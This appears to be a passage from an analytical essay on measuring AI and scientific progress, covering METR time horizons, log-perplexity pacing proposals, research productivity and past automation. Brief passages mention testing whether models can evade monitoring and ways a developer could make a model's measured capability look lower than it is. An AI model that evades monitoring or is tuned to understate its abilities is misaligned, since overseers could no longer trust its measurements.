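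METR originally found that AI time horizons doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2024. Its November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), gives a latest doubling time of about 3.6 months. The rate has therefore risen from 1.7 to 3.3 doublings a year, which makes the line on a logarithmic chart 1.94 times as steep, just short of a doubled pace. Growing from a horizon of one hour to one of 16 hours takes four doublings, or 28 months at the old pace and a little over 14 at the new one.

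The two doubling times come from different sets of tasks. *METR Time Horizons* reports that METR added longer tasks and removed flawed ones in an earlier update. The November update added even longer tasks. Some of the change in slope could therefore come from the change in tasks. A careful comparison would use the same tasks for old and new models wherever both can attempt them.

Long horizons are hard to measure because long tasks are scarce and expensive, as each one requires paying experts for days of work. In spring 2026, Todd estimated from the AECI that Mythos Preview would have a horizon of about 40 hours, but METR's longest task then took 30 hours. When a model succeeds at nearly every task, the estimate depends on a few failures. Understanding AI gave a plausible range of 5 to 66 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. That factor of 13 represents more than a year of progress at the current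 pace. Using newer, harder tasks, METR measured horizons of up to 27 hours for public models.

The slope of METR's time horizon trend is more reliable than the individual horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a pseudonymous reanalysis, allows for errors in the human times, which METR treats as exact although some rest on few attempts or on guesses. An error as large as the typical difference between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. If all the human times are too long by the same factor, every model's horizon is too long by that factor, and the line on the chart moves up without getting steeper. One possible error would change the slope, and ErnestScribbler lacked the data to test for it. If METR gave the hardest tasks to its strongest experts,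 those tasks look shorter than they would be for the people who did the easy ones. The horizons of the latest models would then be too low, and the true trend would be steeper.

We can't be any surer that each doubling of the horizon is an equal amount of progress than we can that each point on the ECI is. Todd notes that many people expect the horizon to grow ever faster, because a model that can plan and correct its mistakes for several weeks should also manage several months. If so, the doubling time could shrink even if research never sped up. A reader of Todd's essay disagreed, arguing that a junior programmer who can finish a feature in a few weeks can't necessarily guide a large project for years.

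A model's time horizon also depends on the success rate chosen. Todd gives Opus 4.6 a horizon of 14 hours at 50% success but only one hour at 80%. The 80% figure matters more to someone who needs reliable work, and the two horizons may grow at different rates.

METR's tasks are also tidier than ordinary work. Most have results that a computer can check, and developers can train models directly on such problems. METR has begun to test judgment as well. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff considered useful, and that models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

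Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compares METR's trend with data on AI use inside OpenAI and Google. Horizons were much shorter in the companies' data, and at 80% success OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than METR's trend would suggest. Four months is a short period, and the companies' tasks differ from METR's, but slower growth in real work would reduce the acceleration factor.

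### Log-perplexity

The last measure, log-perplexity, requires no tasks. A language model processes text in chunks called tokens, which are words or parts of words, and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Log-perplexity is the average negative logarithm of the probabilities it assigned to the tokens that did come next. If the model gives two correct tokens probabilities of 50% and 25%, the natural logarithms are −0.69 and −1.39, so log-perplexity is 1.04. A model that gave a probability of 100% to every correct token would score 0.

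OpenAI tests its models on a fixed snapshot of its own code that it keeps out of their training (Hindustan Times, *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*). GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99, GPT-4 about 0.91 and a recent model about 0.76 (Pachocki, 2026, *Perplexity and Intelligence*). If the scores use natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability the models gave the correct token rose from 37% to 47%.

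Working out how much progress has sped up requires knowing the lowest log-perplexity a model could reach, as well as how far the figure falls each year. That floor is above 0 because some text is impossible to predict, such as the name a programmer chooses for a file, and nobody knows where it is. Multiplying compute by a fixed factor tends to remove a fixed share of the avoidable error, which is the part above the floor, so progress can be measured on that scale. Suppose the figure falls from 0.90 to 0.80 in one year and from 0.80 to 0.70 in the next. If the floor is 0.60, the first year removed a third of the avoidable error and the second removed half, which makes the second year 1.7 times as fast. If the floor is 0.30, the second year was only 1.2 times as fast. For the same reason, nobody can turn the steep fall in OpenAI's curve in 2026 into a definite acceleration factor without assuming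 a floor.

Comparisons between companies are also difficult because companies divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total error of 240. A model that divides the passage into 300 tokens has a log-perplexity of 0.8, while one that uses 240 longer tokens has a log-perplexity of 1.0 and looks worse. Dividing the total error by the number of bytes in the passage gives both models the same figure. Microsoft's head of AI, Mustafa Suleyman, whom Mowshowitz quotes, suggested this for comparisons between laboratories. Microsoft didn't need to do this because its MAI-2 Base model uses OpenAI's tokens. OpenAI also gave Microsoft access to the test text, on which the model scored 0.819. Mowshowitz mentions a concern that OpenAI's own curve might not correct for a change of tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o.

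### The dispute over a shared yardstick

Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published these figures in November 2026 to argue that companies should use log-perplexity as a common measure. Pachocki thinks that pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict vast amounts of text, creates the model's abilities, and that later training mostly draws them out. New abilities have appeared as log-perplexity fell: GPT-4 could reason productively in writing, and the model with a log-perplexity of 0.76 began to solve open problems in mathematics. Nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which value. Benchmarks stop being useful within a few years, but OpenAI has tracked log-perplexity since its early models. Pachocki proposed that companies agree on limits based on this and other measurements, and cross them only after reaching specific milestones in understanding and monitoring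 AI.

Pachocki also cautioned that the figures are hard to compare between companies, don't correspond to any useful task, and leave out progress after pretraining, including reasoning, and that their lowest possible value is unknown. Mowshowitz illustrates the omission of later progress with GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which have almost the same log-perplexity despite being almost three years apart. By this measure alone, OpenAI would seem to have barely advanced from 2023 to late 2025.

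Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's reply, responded in December with the company's own curve. Kaplan, its chief science officer, called the measure an excellent research tool but a flawed basis for a limit. The main objection concerns reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and learns from the results. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* reports Kaplan's figures for four OpenAI models:

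| Model | Log-perplexity | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

From GPT-4o to o3, log-perplexity barely changed, but the AECI rose by 22 points. From GPT-4o to GPT-4.5, log-perplexity fell fourteen times as much, but the AECI rose by only 10 points. A log-perplexity limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3. According to Faisal, Kaplan concludes that log-perplexity tends to set a lower bound on capability but not an upper bound.

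The table may overstate how much more capable o3 is in general, because the AECI favours the checkable tasks on which reinforcement learning works best. But only a very large bias would reverse the result, and Pachocki had already conceded that reasoning drastically increases capability without lowering log-perplexity. He and Kaplan agree that log-perplexity is an incomplete measure but differ on how much weight it deserves. Pachocki cares most about pretraining because its results are the hardest to foresee and because AI may soon produce a burst of discoveries there. Kaplan worries that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which could make models less safe.

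Kaplan also considers the measure easy to manipulate. A company that wants to look fast would test on text similar to its training data, and a company under a limit would want its model to look worse than it is. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give an extreme example. A model that never produces the letter Z could be extremely capable but have infinite perplexity, because it gives no probability to any word that contains a Z. Auditors would catch that, but subtler changes to the training goal or to the tokens may have innocent explanations. Larsen and colleagues still support a limit as one part of a larger agreement. They think it plausible that later training alone could turn existing pretrained models into a superhuman AI researcher, and log-perplexity would not reflect that change.

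Kaplan's alternative, as Faisal describes it, combines a capability score such as the ECI, tests of whether models can evade monitoring, and a measure of how much AI is speeding up AI research. Outside auditors would work inside the companies.

### What speaks for each measure

A capability index is the closest match to the wording of a threshold that refers to capabilities as a whole, as Anthropic's does. It covers all stages of training and remains useful after older benchmarks become too easy to distinguish between models. An evaluator using one should recompute it without the coding tests, and then without the mathematics tests, to see whether the acceleration remains.

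Time horizon is the better measure if the concern is AI that does long stretches of research on its own, and it is the easiest to explain to legislators. The horizon's doubling time is more trustworthy than the latest model's horizon. For decisions about real research, figures from inside companies would be more useful than another round of well-defined test tasks, provided the companies keep the mix of work the same from one period to the next.

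Log-perplexity suits the narrower question of whether pretraining has sped up. Because the test text stays the same, it can show a change that a new set of benchmarks might hide, and a company can measure it as soon as pretraining ends. But it would have been a badly misleading measure of overall progress in the years when reasoning models arrived.

Effective compute is the least convenient to measure, but it expresses progress in the same unit as physical compute, which is one of the causes of that progress. An evaluator can therefore divide out the growth in physical compute to see how much progress is left to attribute to better methods, a necessary step in attributing progress to its causes. Effective compute also fits the older thresholds, whose baselines start in 2018, before most of today's benchmarks existed.

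Chan and colleagues recommend using several metrics together, because one metric's strengths can make up for another's weaknesses. This helps only if evaluators choose the measures and baseline years before they see the results. Otherwise they could pick the 90% acceleration or the 40% one to suit their case. Disagreement between measures can also help locate the cause of an acceleration. If a capability index starts rising faster while log-perplexity keeps falling at its old rate, the cause may be post-training or the choice of benchmarks.

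## Choosing a measure of progress in science and the economy

Evaluators can compare an old AI model with a new one by giving both the same test, but no such test exists for the chemistry of 1990 and the chemistry of 2026. People therefore measure the pace of science by counting what it produces or estimating what it adds to the economy. Most of these measures can double without any extra progress, and some would take decades to show a real doubling.

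### Papers, patents, drugs and crop yields

Papers are easy to count, but it isn't clear whether they measure results or effort. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2017) uses them to measure effort. It compares the 3.5-fold growth in cancer publications between 1975 and 2006 with the years of life saved by better survival. Counting papers as effort is also safer now that AI can draft them, because a paper that takes less work to write doesn't necessarily contain a bigger finding.

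Citations show which papers other researchers use. But as reference lists get longer, a typical paper collects more citations than an equally useful one did decades ago. Researchers call this citation inflation. Citations also take years to accumulate.

Patents cover only the ideas that somebody thought worth protecting, and the trend they show depends heavily on whose patents are counted. *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* (Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues, 2026) matched patents to the records of all private American employers. It found that patents had fallen relative to research effort since the 1970s among publicly listed companies, but that patents per dollar of research and development (R&D) had risen among all companies. Manufacturers' share of breakthrough patents had also fallen from 73% to 12%.

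An advantage of counting approved drugs is that a regulator has checked each one. But the count gives equal weight to a drug that transforms the treatment of a disease and one that barely improves on an older drug. Bloom and colleagues note that only two or three of each year's new drugs become commercial successes.

Performance figures, such as bushels of corn per acre or transistors per chip, come closest to a benchmark because people have measured the same quantity in the same way for decades. But they are narrow. *Issues with Bloom et al's "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"* (Guzey, Rischel and colleagues, 2021) points out that an economist working a century or two earlier would have had to track mechanical gears or vacuum tubes. Progress in vacuum tubes stopped mattering once engineers switched to transistors.

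Expert rankings can compare different kinds of discovery. A survey can ask physicists which of two discoveries from different decades matters more, then count how often they choose discoveries from each decade. But the physicists already know what became of the older discoveries, while the newest have had little time to prove useful. A ranking of famous discoveries also leaves out the ordinary work that makes up most of science.

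### Have papers become less disruptive?

In 2023, Park, Leahey and Funk reported in *Nature* that papers and patents had become steadily less disruptive since the middle of the twentieth century. They used the CD index, which measures whether later researchers cite a paper instead of the work it built on or together with it. For the papers published in the following five years, let F be the number that cite the paper but none of its references, B the number that cite both, and R the number that cite only its references. Then

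CD = (F − B) / (F + B + R)

If F is 6, B is 2 and R is 12, the score is 4 / 20 = 0.2. The maximum is 1, when everybody cites the new paper without citing its predecessors.

A paper with no recorded references scores 1 as soon as anybody cites it, because B and R are then zero. This can produce a false trend. Suppose 10% of papers from one decade and 2% from a later decade lack references, and every other paper scores 0.02. The average falls from 0.118 to 0.04 although science has not changed. Such gaps are common. Pasin and Sixt (2023), in *Dimensions*, found 13 million publications without references in one large database, mostly because the database had never received the reference data.

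*Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science* (Holst, Algaba and colleagues, 2024) argued that this explained the trend in papers. A bug in plotting software had hidden 972,161 papers with a score of 1 from a chart in the *Nature* article, but the article's averages still included them. When Holst and colleagues removed them, the decline almost disappeared for papers and shrank substantially for patents. They also looked up 100 papers that a second database, SciSciNet, listed without references, and found that 93 did have references.

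The original team replied in *Robust Evidence for Declining Disruptiveness* (Park, Leahey and Funk, 2025) that SciSciNet was a poor guide to their own data. About a fifth of the SciSciNet entries they could match to a more detailed database were not research, and the critics' sample included 456 *For Dummies* guides. The database used for the *Nature* article contained 48 of the 100 papers and had the references for 45 of those. When Park and colleagues applied the critics' correction to their original data, they still found that disruptiveness fell by 0.082 between 1945 and 2010, nearly as large as the gap between an average paper and a Nobel-winning one.

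The reply weakens the claim that missing references explain the whole decline, and Park and colleagues also cite studies that find a decline without using citations. The size of the decline remains uncertain. One of Park and colleagues' figures is a drop of 15.5 percentile points, but *The disruption index suffers from citation inflation* (2024) had already argued, about another study, that percentiles exaggerate changes in this index because most scores are so close together. Longer reference lists can also lower scores, since they give later authors more chances to cite something on the list.

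Even a perfect CD index would not measure the pace of progress. A field can advance quickly by building on its own earlier work, which lowers the index. If AI changes how researchers choose their references, the index could change without any change in what they discover.

### Total factor productivity

Economists usually measure innovation in a whole economy by the growth of total factor productivity (TFP), the part of output growth that more labour and capital don't explain. Suppose output grows by 3% in a year in which labour grows by 1.5% and capital by 3%. If labour earns two thirds of national income and capital one third, the extra labour and the extra capital each contribute 1 percentage point of growth, and the remaining point is TFP growth.

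TFP covers every industry, so it can reflect the arrival of entirely new technologies. But it also reflects everything else that makes an economy more or less efficient, such as recessions, regulation and bad management. Guzey and colleagues note that American TFP fell by about 2% between 1973 and 1982. Over the same period, the number of transistors on a chip grew from 3,500 to 134,000, crop yields rose by 16% and life expectancy rose by 2.6 years. Italy's TFP was 5% lower in 2019 than in 1970, but Italian technology is unlikely to have got worse over that time.

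TFP also leaves out most of the value of free products. When readers replaced printed encyclopaedias with Wikipedia, measured output no longer included the book sales and gained almost nothing from Wikipedia. The same could happen if AI gives people free medical advice or free software.

### Growth and the number of researchers

Bloom and colleagues wanted to know how much research it takes to keep a technology improving at a steady rate. Their equation is

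growth rate = research productivity × number of researchers

*Research productivity* is the growth rate divided by the number of researchers. If 1,000 researchers improve a technology by 2% a year, and 2,000 researchers later improve it at the same rate, research productivity has halved.

To estimate the number of researchers, the economists mostly divided R&D spending by the wage of skilled workers. For chips, they added up the research budgets of semiconductor companies, including some that have since declined. From 1971 to 2014, the number of transistors on a chip grew by a steady 35% a year, but sustaining that growth took more than 18 times as many researchers by the end, so research productivity fell by the same factor.

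"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" adapted the method to other fields. For crops, it compared yields with public and private spending on developing better seeds. In medicine, life expectancy grows by a fairly constant number of years per decade, so the paper counted years of life saved instead of a growth rate, and it measured effort by publications or clinical trials. For listed companies, it measured progress by growth in sales, employment or market value. The half-life in the table is the time research productivity takes to fall by half.

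| Field | Measure of progress | Rise in research effort | Fall in research productivity | Half-life |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US economy, since the 1930s | TFP growth | 23-fold | 41-fold | 13 years |
| Chips, 1971–2014 | Growth in transistors per chip | 18-fold | 18-fold | 10 years |
| Corn, 1969–2009, seed research only | Yield growth | 23-fold | 52-fold | 7 years |
| Corn, 1969–2009, with crop protection | Yield growth | 5-fold | 12-fold | 11 years |
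| New drugs, 1970–2015 | Approvals | 9-fold | 5-fold | 20 years |
| Heart disease, 1968–2011 | Years of life saved per clinical trial | 24-fold | 25-fold | 10 years |
| Listed companies, over three decades | Sales growth | 4-fold | 9-fold | 6 years |

The exact factors depend on what counts as relevant research, as the two rows for corn show. For cotton, research productivity rises slightly under the broader definition. Cancer research became more productive until the mid-1980s and much less productive afterwards. A clinical trial in 1985 was associated with more than eight years of life saved per 100,000 people, compared with just over one year for a trial in 2006. Still, research productivity declined over the whole period in almost every series the economists examined.

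### How AI could double research productivity without speeding up progress

If research productivity across the economy halves every 13 years, a country has to double its research effort every 13 years to keep growing at the same rate. In the past it did so mainly by paying for more researchers. If the number of researchers stopped growing and AI doubled what each could achieve over the next 13 years, the gain would only offset the fall in productivity, and progress would continue at the same pace, as it did for algorithms in the hypothetical AI laboratory's second year.

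The Genesis Mission's goal of doubling the productivity of American research within a decade looks harder to reach because research productivity has been falling. At the historical rate of decline, it would drop to about 59% of its present level in ten years, and AI would have to multiply that reduced level by 3.4 to double today's productivity.

A sudden doubling would also fade. Bloom and colleagues describe the decline with the formula

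research productivity = α × A^(−β)

where A is the level of technology, α is a constant, and β describes how quickly further growth gets harder. They estimate β at 0.2 for chips and 3.4 for the economy. Doubling the number of transistors on a chip therefore lowers research productivity by only 13%, while doubling the economy's TFP lowers it by a factor of more than ten.

Suppose AI doubled α once, in an economy that had been growing steadily, and research effort kept rising as before. Growth would double at first, then slow because researchers would use up the easier ideas sooner. According to the formula, growth would be only a third above its old rate after 13 years, and would keep falling back towards it. TFP would still end up about 23% higher than without the doubling, which is a large gain. To keep the pace doubled, AI would have to go on improving.

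The method also counts spending on AI as research input. If a research institute spends the equivalent of ten scientists' salaries on AI computing, the equation counts that as ten more researchers. Measured research productivity rises only if AI contributes more than those ten scientists would have. An evaluator who overlooked this could find flat productivity and conclude that AI had contributed nothing.

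### Objections to the finding

Guzey and colleagues object that the result depends on how one defines an idea. Research productivity has fallen 18-fold if each idea adds a fixed percentage to the number of transistors, but has risen about 64,000-fold if each idea adds a fixed number of transistors. The rise is so large because chips gained over a million times as many transistors a year in 2014 as in 1971. The same data fit both assumptions. Guzey and colleagues also object that Bloom and colleagues treat medical progress as linear but crop yields as exponential, although yields have grown roughly linearly.

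Bloom and colleagues replied that ideas have no natural unit, and that their real question was whether exponential growth is getting harder to sustain. It is if yields grow only linearly while research effort grows exponentially. This seems a good answer to a narrower question than the one in their title, but it doesn't show that scientists are having fewer good ideas. The narrower question is also the one that matters for most claims about a doubled pace, since these too compare percentage growth rates.

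The size of the decline is less certain than its direction. When Bloom and colleagues count chip research more narrowly, the factor of 18 falls to 8. Guzey and colleagues show that a few further assumptions, such as talented engineers leaving for software companies, could eliminate the decline, but they find that outcome implausible.

Fort and colleagues point out that growth can slow relative to research either because research yields fewer ideas or because each idea adds less to growth, and the equation gives the same result in both cases. So they studied separately how a company's R&D spending relates to its patents and how its patents relate to its later growth. A 10% increase in R&D spending came with about 2.6% more patents in the late 1970s and about 4.8% more by the 2010s. The link between patents and later growth held steady. The growth that patents didn't predict declined, perhaps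 because companies now learn less from each other's inventions.

*The Rising Returns to R&D* (2025) reports that an extra dollar of research brought an American manufacturing company larger gains in 2018 than in 1976, but that new inventions also made competitors' technology obsolete sooner. A company can therefore profit more from research while the economy gains little.

Patents are only some of the ideas that matter, and Fort and colleagues' estimates don't prove that the extra spending caused the extra patents. But their data show the same gap between research spending and growth that Bloom and colleagues found. Companies' research spending tripled while growth in sales per worker stayed roughly flat. The two teams disagree about where this gap arises. If it arises after the invention, AI could double the supply of ideas and growth might still hardly change.

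### How long a doubling would take to show

If a country's productivity grows by 1% a year on average, with a standard deviation of 1.5 percentage points, growth falls between −0.5% and 2.5% in about two years out of three. If AI then raised the average to 2%, a single year of 2% growth would not prove that the average had risen, because such years were common before.

Averaging over several years reduces the noise. If the years are independent, the average of n years has a standard error of 1.5/√n points. By the usual 5% standard, the average has to lie 1.96 standard errors above the old rate to count as a significant change. The difference to detect is 1 point, so

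1.96 × 1.5/√n = 1, which gives n ≈ 8.6

Detecting the doubling would therefore take about nine years. Even then, the chance of detecting it is only about one half, because an average of exactly 2% lies at the limit and random variation can push the measured average below it. For an 80% chance, 2.80 replaces 1.96 in the calculation and the wait is about 18 years.

This assumes we know that the old average was exactly 1%. If we had to estimate it from the previous 40 years, it would take about 32 years to have an 80% chance of detecting the change. With only 20 years of earlier data, it would take about 150. In real economies, good and bad years also come in runs, which leaves fewer independent observations and lengthens the wait further. With these figures and independent years, a decade as bad as America's 1973–1982 would have less than a 1% chance of occurring.

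The time needed to detect a change in growth is inversely proportional to the square of the change. Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2025), in *AI in Science*, would call a rise in long-run growth from 2% to 4% transformational. That rise is twice the change in the example, so with equal noise it would take a quarter as long to detect, or about five years for an 80% chance. The paper also cites the economist Daron Acemoglu's estimate that AI will add at most 0.66% to TFP over ten years, leaving aside any revolution in science itself. That is less than 0.07 percentage points a year, so with the same noise it would take about 2,000 years to have even a 50% chance of detecting it.

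Field-specific measures can show a doubling much sooner. If a regulator approves about 40 new drugs a year, give or take about six by chance, a year with 80 approvals would stand out at once. But those drugs would reflect discoveries made long before, because a drug has to pass trials first. Similarly, a new crop variety has to reach farmers, and a factory may need new machines before it can use a better process. Even the CD index can't score a paper until five years of later papers are available.

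These delays add to the time needed to separate a trend from noise. Suppose AI doubled the economic value of new discoveries in 2027 and each took exactly ten years to reach the economy. Productivity growth would then rise in 2037, and in the example with a known baseline, economists would have an 80% chance of detecting the rise by about 2055. If some discoveries took five years and others fifteen, growth would rise gradually and the change would be harder to date. An evaluator who needs an answer sooner has to look at earlier stages, such as how many drug candidates succeed in their first trials in patients, even though some of those drugs will never reach the market.

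## Whether earlier automation sped up research

Judging a field by its early stages is risky, even when the final results take too long to wait for. Between 1950 and 2010, the tools for early-stage drug research became enormously faster and cheaper, but the number of new drugs per dollar of research fell about a hundredfold.

### Drug discovery and DNA sequencing

A drug usually starts as one of many compounds that might act on a disease. *High-throughput screening* uses robots to test thousands of compounds at a time, often against a single protein. *Combinatorial chemistry* supplies compounds by joining chemical building blocks in many ways, and DNA sequencing helps find genes and proteins worth targeting. Scannell, in *Eroom's Law and the decline in the productivity of biopharmaceutical R&D*, compares the efficiency gains from screening, sequencing and similar tools to Moore's law, the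 steady growth in the number of transistors on a chip. Sequencing improved even faster than chips.

Over the same sixty years, the number of drugs the US regulator approved per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research halved about every nine years. Scannell and three colleagues named this trend *Eroom's law* in 2012, spelling Moore backwards. Approvals stayed at about 20 to 30 a year until around 2010, but the industry kept up that pace by spending far more per drug. The trend doesn't prove that the new tools were useless, since approvals might have fallen without them, but one might have expected tools that much better to raise the pace.

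Scannell's main explanation is that the industry sped up the wrong step. Before a company tries a compound in patients, it tests the compound on cells, animals or computer models of the disease. How well these tests predict results in patients matters more than how many compounds a company can test.

Suppose a test's scores correlate at 0.5 with how well compounds work in patients, and both follow a bell curve. The top scorer among 1,000 compounds will be, on average, 1.6 standard deviations better in patients than a typical compound. Testing 100,000 compounds raises this to 2.2, a gain of about a third for a hundred times as many tests. If the correlation meanwhile drops from 0.5 to 0.37, the gain disappears.

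Scannell argues that the tests in use got worse on average, because success made the best ones redundant. Tests on animals with bacterial infections or high blood pressure reliably predicted which drugs would work in people. Companies found those drugs, the patents expired, and cheap generic copies took over. Generics rose from about a third of American prescriptions in 1994 to more than 90% now. There is little profit in competing with a good drug that sells for a tenth of its original price, so research moved to diseases such as advanced Alzheimer's and metastatic cancers, for which laboratory tests are worse at predicting which drugs will work. Researchers also rightly gave up some productive methods, including experiments on patients in the 1950s and 1960s that would horrify people today.

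Companies also had a financial reason to keep investing in chemistry, which was already fast. A patent protects a new compound, but once early trials show that an approach to treating a disease works in people, competitors can copy it. A company that develops a better laboratory test therefore shares much of the benefit with its rivals. In 2018 companies had about 1,500 cancer compounds in human trials, although nearly everyone involved considered the laboratory tests behind them inadequate. Scannell's account is persuasive, but it does not show how much of the hundredfold fall came from each cause.

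The decline stopped around 2010, and approvals have roughly doubled since. Cheaper genome sequencing probably contributed. The cost of sequencing a human genome fell from about $100 million in 2001 to less than $1,000 twenty years later, so researchers can now find patients whose illness comes from the same genetic fault. If a rare disease has one simple genetic cause, they can often build a laboratory test for it that predicts well. Genetic methods have helped much less with common diseases, in which single faults play a smaller part.

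As a result, new drugs have fewer eligible patients on average. If the number of new drugs doubled while patients per drug halved, a count of drugs would show a doubled pace, but the drugs would reach no more patients than before. Scannell calls the recovery in productivity modest compared with the earlier fall.

### Software and chip design

Early programmers had to write in the machine's own instructions. High-level languages let them write something closer to ordinary formulas, which a program called a compiler translates for the machine. *No Silver Bullet* (Brooks, 1986) reports that most observers credited these languages with at least a fivefold gain in programmers' productivity. This figure summarizes opinion rather than measurements, and it describes the production of software, not what people then achieved with it.

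Brooks, a computer scientist, predicted that no single development in technology or management would bring even a tenfold gain in the following decade. The argument divides programming into essential and accidental work. Essential work means deciding what a program should do, designing how its parts fit together and testing that design. Accidental work means expressing the design in a programming language and getting it to run on a particular machine. If accidental work takes up a share *a* of the total time, a tool that eliminates it entirely multiplies productivity by

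1 / (1 − a)

For a tenfold gain, accidental work would have to take up nine tenths of the time, and Brooks doubted that it still did.

Earlier tools had already removed the largest obstacles. Suppose a program once took 100 hours and a high-level language cut that to 20. If half of the remaining time is accidental work, even a perfect tool can save only 10 more hours, which is a twofold gain. Brooks makes a similar point about time-sharing, which let programmers get results at once instead of waiting while their jobs sat in a queue. People don't notice improvements in response time below about a tenth of a second.

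The rule assumes that every project needs the same mix of work. In the hypothetical AI laboratory, coding was half of the work and became four times as fast. If its projects needed a fixed mix, researchers would be 1.6 times as productive rather than twice as productive, because extra code would not help them.

The prediction was narrower than its title suggests. Brooks expected that many improvements together could bring a tenfold gain if developers pursued them consistently. He also did not measure how much of programming was essential. In 1986, AI meant such things as speech recognition and expert systems, which apply rules collected from human specialists. Brooks thought it would do little for programming because deciding what to say was harder than saying it. AI models can now also propose and test designs, which is essential work by Brooks's definition. The formula still holds, but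 a tool can remove a larger share of the work than Brooks assumed.

Chip design shows that a tool can be indispensable without speeding up progress. Engineers used to draw circuits by hand, but now they describe in code what a chip should do, and software works out much of the transistor layout. Output per researcher, counted in transistors, rose more than 60,000-fold between 1971 and 2014, yet the number of transistors on a chip kept growing at the steady yearly rate described in the previous section.

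Much of that gain came from better manufacturing, and the figures do not separate it from the effect of design software. But nobody could have placed billions of transistors by hand, so growth would probably have slowed without the software. Design software may therefore have made growth much faster than it would otherwise have been, even though growth was no faster than in the past.

### Computer networks and a motion sensor

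Many things change over several decades, so long-term trends can't isolate the effect of one tool. Two technologies allow a better test because researchers gained access to them at different times or without warning.

BITNET, a network that carried email and files between universities, connected three institutions in 1981, 66 by 1984 and 225 by 1990. In *Restructuring Research*, Agrawal and Goldfarb (2006) studied 270 American universities using 16,495 papers published in seven electrical engineering journals between 1981 and 1991. For each pair of universities, they recorded whether researchers from both had written a paper together in a given year. They then compared changes in collaboration among pairs where both universities had joined BITNET with changes among the other pairs.

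Once both universities in a pair had joined the network, they were about 40% more likely to collaborate, after allowing for changes in their departments' funding, publications and numbers of young researchers. For pairs of a top-ranked and a middle-ranked university the increase was 133%, and it was largest for those close together. The network itself probably caused the increase, because collaboration did not start to rise until after both had joined, and it did not rise when only one had. That pattern makes it less likely that ambitious universities were joining networks and looking for partners independently.

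However, collaboration is only a step towards a discovery. The seven journals did not publish more papers over time, so each extra paper from a middle-ranked university took the place of another paper. Agrawal and Goldfarb had no data on how much time and money the research took, and they say they can't tell whether overall productivity rose.

*ICT, Collaboration, and Innovation* (Wernsdorf, Nagler and Watzinger, 2022) compares patenting within 15 miles of universities that had joined BITNET with patenting around universities that joined later. After a university joined, nearby inventors filed 0.3 more university patents a year per 100,000 inhabitants. That is 34% of the later average around connected universities, but a different statistical model gives a gain of only about 11%. Most of the extra patents came from teams, especially new ones, and from places outside big cities.

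The average patent also received about 13% fewer citations. In the main model, the increase in the number of patents outweighed this loss, but if the true increase was only 11%, the two would roughly cancel out. Companies' inventors filed about nine patents per 100,000 inhabitants, so the extra 0.3 would raise the combined local total by only about 3%. Wernsdorf and colleagues found no clear effect on companies' patents, though their estimate was too imprecise to rule one out.

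The second technology, Kinect, automated part of the research itself. Microsoft launched this motion-sensing camera for its Xbox game console in November 2010. A week later, a Spanish student released software that connected it to other devices. Kinect cost $150, while earlier depth cameras cost $10,000 to $20,000. It also did much of what researchers had been writing their own programs to do, such as tracking a moving body in three dimensions.

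Furman and Teodoridis (2020), in *Automation, Research Technology, and Researchers' Trajectories*, compared researchers' publications in the four years before and after the launch of Kinect. Their database covered nearly 200 journals and more than 1,800 conferences in computer science and electrical engineering. They matched motion-sensing researchers with others who, before the launch, had similar numbers of publications and co-authors and a similar range of topics. After the launch, the motion-sensing researchers increased their output and the variety of their topics more than their matches did. The effect was modest for those already in the field and larger for newcomers. One newcomer, who had worked on sound waves, began to use sound and video to detect seizures in infants.

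The comparison probably overstates the benefit to newcomers. To count as a newcomer, a researcher had to publish on motion sensing after the launch, whereas the matched researchers could have stopped publishing. The newcomers would therefore have published more on average even if Kinect had helped nobody. The result for researchers already in the field doesn't have this problem. The low price may also explain part of the effect, as Furman and Teodoridis acknowledge.

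One researcher said that the field was moving from studying how to capture shape and motion to studying how to use the information. This was a gain, because more people could work on the second, harder question. But the extra papers do not show that they answered it any faster.

### How the remaining tasks limit growth

The same question arises for the whole economy: how much more can people produce if machines do some tasks extremely well? In *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026), the economists Jones and Tonetti study American business since 1950. They call the tasks that hold back the rest "weak links".

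How much weak links matter depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which describes how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. If σ is 0, production needs every task in fixed proportions. If it is below 1, even an infinite amount of one task can't fully replace another. Jones and Tonetti use 0.3, based on studies of how businesses substitute machines for workers. Suppose machines become infinitely good at tasks that account for a share *s* of all costs. If the output of the other tasks stays the same, total output is multiplied by

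(1 / (1 − s))^(σ / (1 − σ))

Software accounts for about 2% of the American economy, so performing its tasks infinitely well would add less than 1% to output. Doing the same for all the mental work that people could do remotely on a computer, which Jones and Tonetti put at a third of the economy, would add about 19%. That gain depends heavily on σ, the elasticity of substitution between tasks. If σ were 0.75, output would more than triple.

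The calculation also assumes that people contribute nothing elsewhere once machines take over their work. If they moved to the remaining tasks and were equally useful there, those tasks would get 1.5 times the resources, and total output would rise by about 78% instead of 19%. (If σ is 0, this version reduces to Brooks's rule.) Scientists have unusual freedom to decide how to spend their time, so moving people around is probably easier in research than in most work, and the 19% figure is therefore too pessimistic for research.

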